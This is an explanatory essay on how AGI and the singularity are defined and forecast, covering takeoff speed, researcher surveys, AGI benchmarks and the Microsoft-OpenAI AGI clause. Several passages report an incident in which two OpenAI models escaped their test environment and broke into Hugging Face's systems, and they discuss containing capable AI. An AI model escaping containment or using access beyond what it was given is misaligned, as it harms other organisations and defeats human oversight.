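# AGI, the singularity and the speed of AI takeoff

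## What is being forecast: capability, deployment and social change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks, which humans and how much supervision the system may need. The singularity is a looser term that can mean AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or some other abrupt change in human affairs. Forecasters have predicted dates for both and often treat them as one event. During 2026, several heads of AI companies announced that one or the other had begun.

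At the end of January, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026). In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor a few hours later that by "singularity" he means "the era that we're in". Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and three days later a podcast came out in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same claim. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported his remark alongside an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before, in which two of its models escaped their closed environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and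 data.

The biggest claims about AGI came in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself isn't officially calling the model AGI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but said it had come in bits and pieces.

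Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang had already declared AGI on a podcast in March, when he took it to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post left out that test, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained in Business Today that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters".

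Altman's announcements reversed the usual order of AGI and the singularity. In the usual account, which Shivam's *AI singularity explained* sets out, AI first reaches the human level and then brings on a singularity by improving itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who made the term popular, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans with machines around 2045. Altman announced the singularity in July. In August he told TIME magazine that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI before the end of 2026, and the company's head of research, Mark Chen, said it was about 80 per cent of the way there, as Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported. OpenAI's "AGI era" followed in September. Altman has also said that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central, so his usage isn't fixed. Huang accepts AGI but has dismissed talk of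 the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

Much of this disagreement is about words. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, which starts while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. A gradual singularity can begin before AGI exists, unlike a break that AGI sets off. Even if forecasters agreed on the words, it would still be unclear what kind of event each one is dating.

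### From a working system to a changed society

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasts tend to run together:

- **Capability existence:** for the first time, an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
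- **Operational deployment:** companies have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states, and does so at a significant scale.

In their example of two seemingly conflicting forecasts, an AI researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that can do an accountant's job. Firms still have to buy it, connect it to their records, work out who answers for its mistakes and decide what their present accountants will do. If these steps take fifteen years to show up in the employment figures, both forecasts were right. They would contradict each other only if the researcher had also predicted quick adoption,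 or if the economist had denied that such a system could exist by 2030. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists when its effects will appear, so much of the public argument over dates is between forecasts of different things.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But they also cite these two dates as an example of how question wording affects answers, so not all of the 69-year gap can be attributed to deployment.

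Electricity is the standard precedent for estimating the lag between adopting a technology and seeing productivity rise. American factories adopted it two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing as a whole. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the lag will carry over to AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly through data centres (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and because a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The user count shows that access can spread very fast, but it is little evidence of how soon productivity will follow, because opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm around a new tool.

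Astra is a current example. Its capabilities existed before 3 September, but OpenAI had held the model back for extra safety work. OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations first, planned to give paying customers access within days, and kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for selected partners. A single model can therefore have several deployment dates, depending on the ability.

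The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look for social effects in real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates. The 5 or 10 per cent growth that some AI executives talk about would push them up enormously. Real rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little to them. He also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

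None of this can refute Huang. Bond prices record what investors expect to happen to the economy, and investors can be wrong; even if they are right, an AI with human-level abilities could exist for years before growth picked up. (Halperin happens to think that Huang is wrong about the abilities too.)

Capability, deployment and social change don't always come in that order. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, harming another company even though no one had deployed them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to respond to capabilities as they appear, while labour and education policy can wait until economic effects show.

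### Superintelligence, self-improvement and takeoff

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that did every office job about as well as a typical employee would be AGI by many definitions but nowhere near superintelligence. Altman's company, OpenAI, also distinguishes the two. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. So four months after Altman placed the world "in the singularity", his company was still treating superintelligence as something that nobody had built.

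The usual route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. AI's role can range from writing some of the engineers' code to running the whole research process while people only watch. In 2025 Altman wrote of a "larval version" of the loop and stressed that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code with full autonomy. Astra falls somewhere between the two ends of this range. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

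Whether a loop of this kind accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI gets better at it. If AI tools double the pace of research, a laboratory can build its next system in six months instead of twelve. That system is an even better researcher, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If its greater ability more than makes up for the added difficulty, each round takes less time than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion. If the added difficulty is greater, the rounds lengthen and the process fades out.

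Sarma and colleagues use "takeoff" for the time between human-level AI and substantially superhuman systems, while other writers mean the time until AI has transformed the economy. A fast takeoff, usually put at days to about a year, happens too quickly for institutions to respond while it is under way. A gradual transformation takes years or decades, and weaker systems have large effects before stronger ones arrive. AI capabilities and the economy may also change at different speeds. AI might go from human-level to superhuman in a single year, while the economy takes twenty years to absorb it.

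Arguments about takeoff depend on whether growth is linear, exponential or faster than exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the doubling time stays constant. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. The linear quantity gains 0.2 a year, and the exponential one doubles every five years. For the faster-than-exponential quantity, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 years and the third 1.25 years.

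| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

Someone who measured only at the start and in year five could not tell the columns apart. The third reaches infinity at year ten, because its endless series of doubling times (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) adds up to ten years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the wider use of the word is borrowed from this one. Some faster-than-exponential curves have no such point. If the doublings took 5 years, then 5/2, then 5/3, then 5/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, so the curve would eventually exceed any exponential but stay finite on every date.

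Real measurements are harder to classify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete with at least even odds, measured by the time a human expert would need. Shivam reports a rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings in two years, roughly one every three months. Two readings fit any of the three shapes, not just an exponential, so telling them apart requires the readings in between.

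A shrinking interval can mislead as well. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took 444 days between two of its leading models, then 186 to the next, then 73, according to figures that Shivam takes from Forbes. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. Had that gone on, the next would have lasted 29 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. Across 2026 the gap has instead averaged roughly 60 days. (Release dates are a poor measure of capability in any case, since a company's marketing partly decides what counts as a new version.)

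Two questions remain. Are AGI and the singularity separate milestones, so that either could happen first or without the other? And how does the speed of takeoff affect when AI transforms society and how much anyone can do while it happens?

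## What counts as AGI

Whether AGI and the singularity are separate milestones depends partly on how forecasters define AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. People have since disagreed over which tasks count, which humans set the standard and whether the system has to work alone. Depending on the definition, AGI arrived in 2023 or is still generations away.

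### Work that people are paid to do

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, so a system that did all desk work and no physical work might qualify under only some readings. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see a merit in the definition, which is that economic value could serve as a yardstick regardless of how a system works internally. But they object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing because the law or public opinion keeps it out of use. They would therefore count a system as AGI once it has shown it can do the work, even if nobody uses it.

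Surveys of AI researchers have used stricter definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses two. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Because the first definition covers "every task", a single exception is enough to delay the date at which it is met. A machine that outperformed surgeons but cost ten times as much wouldn't qualify.

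*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a milder standard for its own survey: machines that together do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Naming a year keeps the standard fixed. When machines take over a task, people tend to move to other work, so "most economically valuable work" in 2035 may cover different tasks from those OpenAI had in mind in 2018.

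### Mental abilities

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale, the Levels of AGI, which grades performance and generality separately. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, to be rated at that level. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue counts as an Exceptional narrow system.

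Autonomy has its own scale, from a tool under a person's control to an agent that works alone. A closely supervised system could therefore be Competent AGI, even though it would not meet OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many existing definitions and place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional.

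Generality has only two values in this scheme, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scheme for stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Both tasks remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also develops AI systems that the scheme would grade.

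*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The tests cover ten broad abilities drawn from the theory, each worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

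| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

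The zero for storage comes from tests such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or the plot of a film seen last weekend. Developers work around the gap by feeding the model a long record of everything that has happened so far, so that its working memory substitutes for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are.

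When the scores are added up, a system with zero on storage and full marks on everything else would reach 90 per cent and still forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues admit this drawback and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the averaging. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would put GPT-5 at zero instead of 57 per cent, because one of its scores is zero.

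Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list ten faculties of their own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), but don't combine the results into a total score. Testers would give the same private tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, have an independent party check the results, and calculate the share of the sample that the AI outperforms on each faculty. An AI above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half of the sample on every faculty. This procedure partly addresses the complaint that laboratories mark their own work, but Burnell and colleagues published no scores for any model, and they concede that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

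### Learning and discovery

A system could do well on all these tests because its developers had trained it on similar ones. François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC series of AI tests, therefore looks at how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

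The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People can solve all of the games. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the leading models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved and on its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

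Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and most of what people learn to do lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of these games. Efficiency here also refers to the number of moves, not the cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game and spent almost $19,000 on Astra's best run.

Legg now distinguishes two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including the kind that produces new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after Minimal AGI, as The Decoder reported. To qualify as Minimal AGI, a system would have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then human teams would have to search for months without finding something ordinary that it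 can't do. One persistent failure would disqualify it, even if its average score were high.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's full version. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, up to those of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, as well as physical intelligence, according to the transcript in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He considers proving a conjecture a lesser feat than coming up with an important new one. The two founders could therefore give dates for AGI several years apart while disagreeing only about what the term means.

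Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, February). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built something like the necessary starting point, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a knowledge cutoff of 1913. They had to filter out later text that had slipped into the archives, and they wrote a benchmark of 2,344 historical events partly to check that the model doesn't know about events after 1913.

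Their training text came to 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tiny by current standards. A model that passed Hassabis's test after training on so little would be very impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the cause might simply be too little training text. Almost every human would fail too, so the test measures whether a machine can match the best human minds and is a poor guide to when machines can do what most people do.

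### The best systems of late 2026

The table compares current systems with these definitions, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to meet. It begins with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss almost any subject and attempt a huge variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to do the tasks reliably.

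| Definition | Standard | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Generality above all | Met since 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Nearly met |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Typical human cognitive tasks, no findable weak point | Nearly met |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Any human skill, learned as efficiently | Met on ARC-AGI-3, unmet in general |
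| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | Unmet |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unmet |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities, including the greatest | Unmet |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply | Unmet |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Unmet |

The two "nearly met" verdicts are the most debatable, because nobody has run a complete set of tests for either. In September Legg said it was premature to declare AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had raised his odds of Minimal AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reported. With 2028 then thirteen months away, he evidently thought Minimal AGI was close but had not yet been reached.

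Hendrycks and colleagues listed no model after GPT-5 on their site in August 2026, so their 57 per cent figure is out of date. Current models would surely score higher, but full marks would require them to keep learning and remembering after training. Hassabis named both abilities in April as ones AI still lacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has nevertheless brought his estimate for AGI forward twice within a year. In December 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and in October he expected it in two or three years.

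These systems are hard to classify because their abilities are so uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. Yet OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published two days before the proof, that its agents completed only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

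The two results come from different companies' systems, so they don't describe a single model. Still, they show that a system's best performance is a poor guide to how well it does an ordinary afternoon's work. This may be partly because a model working in Lean can check immediately whether a step is valid, while many research tasks offer no such check.

A definition based on averages lets strong results in mathematics make up for failures elsewhere. Those results count for little on the Levels of AGI, which grade a system on what it can do across most tasks, and a single failure rules out high-level machine intelligence. Brockman, who put AGI at "70 to 80%" complete earlier in 2026, expects the first AGI to be uneven but still good enough at its weakest to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. By that standard, the 46 per cent figure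 is more informative about progress towards AGI than the Riemann hypothesis.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as "the system". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an external memory hides a weakness in the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its tools, because the human brain also has specialised parts and nobody uses the bare model. They accept the awkward consequence that adding a tool can make a system more intelligent. This choice can greatly affect the score. With Astra, the same model goes from under two-thirds to almost perfect when the surrounding software preserves its reasoning.

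### Why the survey dates are 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time deployment takes. The questionnaire doesn't support this, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents were asked to estimate when machines could do every occupation, whether or not anyone used them to do it.

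On that reading the gap is very hard to justify. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't claim to know its cause. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in the first survey, from 2016, researchers put full automation 122 years away.

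Several features of the questions could have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may have ignored the instruction and allowed for adoption, which would make Sarma and colleagues' explanation partly right. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about machine intelligence.

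A separate experiment within the survey shows how sensitive such answers are. Half of the respondents received fixed years and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. For the same milestone, high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied even odds after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys it moved thirteen years closer, less than the difference between the two ways of asking. (That shift was probably real all the same, since even the slower group in 2023 was ahead of the combined forecast from 2022, which was 37 years.)

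The forecasts for particular tasks give another reason for caution. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Their date was also slightly later than 2047, the year by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task, presumably including mathematics. Both headline dates are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023, before most of the progress a forecaster would now consider.

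### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, think the search for the right definition of AGI is misguided. They argued this in *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote for AI Snake Oil after some commentators hailed OpenAI's o3 model as AGI in 2025.

Their example of a real milestone is the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and changed the world at once. They argue that AGI would have neither property, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

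Researchers disagree about whether anyone could tell that a system is AGI. Definitions based on economic impact depend on the state of the world as well as the machine. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on human-like understanding are hard to apply because we can't easily see what goes on inside a model, and those based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that pass the benchmark. Morris and colleagues propose judging a system's potential before anyone deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no laboratory can reproduce the messiness of real work well enough, so people will recognise AGI only in retrospect. The ARC-AGI-3 test partly supports their view. Every leading model had failed it, but within six months models had nearly solved it, and its designers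 declined to conclude that AGI had arrived.

Researchers also disagree about AGI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, however capable it becomes, to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, because knowledge of how to build such models leaks across borders within months. Morris and colleagues suggest that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", but offer little argument for it.

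Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on separating a system's capability from its power, which people grant by giving it access to money, machines or the internet. They argue that people can choose to keep an AI under supervision however capable it becomes. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult example for this view, because nobody had meant to give OpenAI's models that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that people designed the environment badly and can design the next one better. But that means more capable systems need stronger containment, so people still need to respond to a rise in capability.

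The last premise is that AGI needn't lead quickly to superintelligence. They point out that AI already does much of the work in AI research, yet progress still depends on computing power, money and data collected from the physical world. They concede that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might accelerate without limit, so they want early-warning systems. Definitions of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, they add, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

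That concession suggests how to answer them. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but adulthood is important, and the law draws a line at eighteen because voting and contracts require one. More precise thresholds can replace a vague one if they track whatever made it seem important. Sarma and colleagues propose two: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress, whether or not anyone called the system AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, since they object to the single threshold.

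### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights once AGI arrived. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was far too loose to determine when that had happened. Until October 2025 the decision was OpenAI's alone, and Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the agreement, according to Fortune (2025).

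One way OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the term precise was to tie it to profit. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Applying this test still required judgement, because it depended on the profits a system *could* generate rather than those it had already earned. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that profit has little to do with general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions.

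In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, whether or not AGI was reached, so less depended on a declaration of AGI than before.

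The panel arrangement lasted six months, until the companies replaced it with fixed dates on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI also gave AGI less prominence in a new statement of principles that month.

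Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to agree on a workable definition of AGI. They tried a profit target, then a panel, and finally settled on fixed dates. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, neither Microsoft's licence nor OpenAI's payments depended on whether he was right.

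## What counts as the singularity

Writers disagree about whether the singularity is the arrival of a machine, a period of years, the limit of what anyone can foresee or a feature of a curve on a graph. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) leaves the question open by calling it "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) finds nine meanings in use and notes that many writers combine several of them. The five senses that matter most for forecasts differ in what would show that a singularity had happened and in whether the people living through it could tell.

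### A break in human affairs

The oldest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and game theory who died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in a tribute, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, which made it look as though humanity was nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

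Ulam described the conversation in one sentence. He didn't date it or say who chose the word "singularity", and he didn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The two mathematicians may therefore have had in mind a breakdown of all pattern, rather than a curve shooting upwards.

Taken literally, the remark describes a moment that nobody could date. Human affairs as people knew them also ended when farming arrived, and again when factories did. Unless someone specifies what has to stop, no observation can settle whether the break has happened, and people could recognise it only by looking back. Von Neumann's predictions were also fallible. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but after the war von Neumann considered another calamity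 extremely likely and almost immediate, and it never came.

### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People now cite this passage for the singularity, although Good didn't use that word in it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

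I. J. Good's best-known line is that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later writers, including Sandberg, quote the line without the condition.

Good's sense covers both the moment when the first ultraintelligent machine exists and the process that follows. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It runs away if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, and the total never exceeds a thousand. With an average of 1.1, the twenty-fifth round after the first hundred alone brings more than a thousand. A laboratory that kept good records could in principle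 tell whether its own average was above one, although improvements don't come in standard sizes.

A sudden shock to the public is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, because steady progress could cause the same shock. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People hardly notice differences between systems far below the human level but are very sensitive to differences near it, so the machines would seem to them to stand still for decades and then leap past everyone.

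### The limit to prediction

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2016) credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, with introducing the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. The term became widely known through his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

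Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed. The intelligence needn't be an AI. It could also come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

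Vinge added a claim about knowledge to Good's idea. He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They had once set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead. Yudkowsky explains the strong version of the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

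Vinge also warned that most speculation about superhuman minds concerned the wrong kind, which he called "weak superhumanity". A human-level mind running at a million times normal speed would be formidable, but it would still be only weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of intelligence, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight.

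A limit to prediction has no single date, because it depends on who is predicting and how far ahead they look. *The event horizon is near*, a blog post, compares it to the horizon of a black hole, which always appears further down to someone falling in. Failed forecasts aren't enough to show that the limit has arrived. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong by decades about the Riemann hypothesis, but they had misjudged ordinary progress, with no superintelligence involved.

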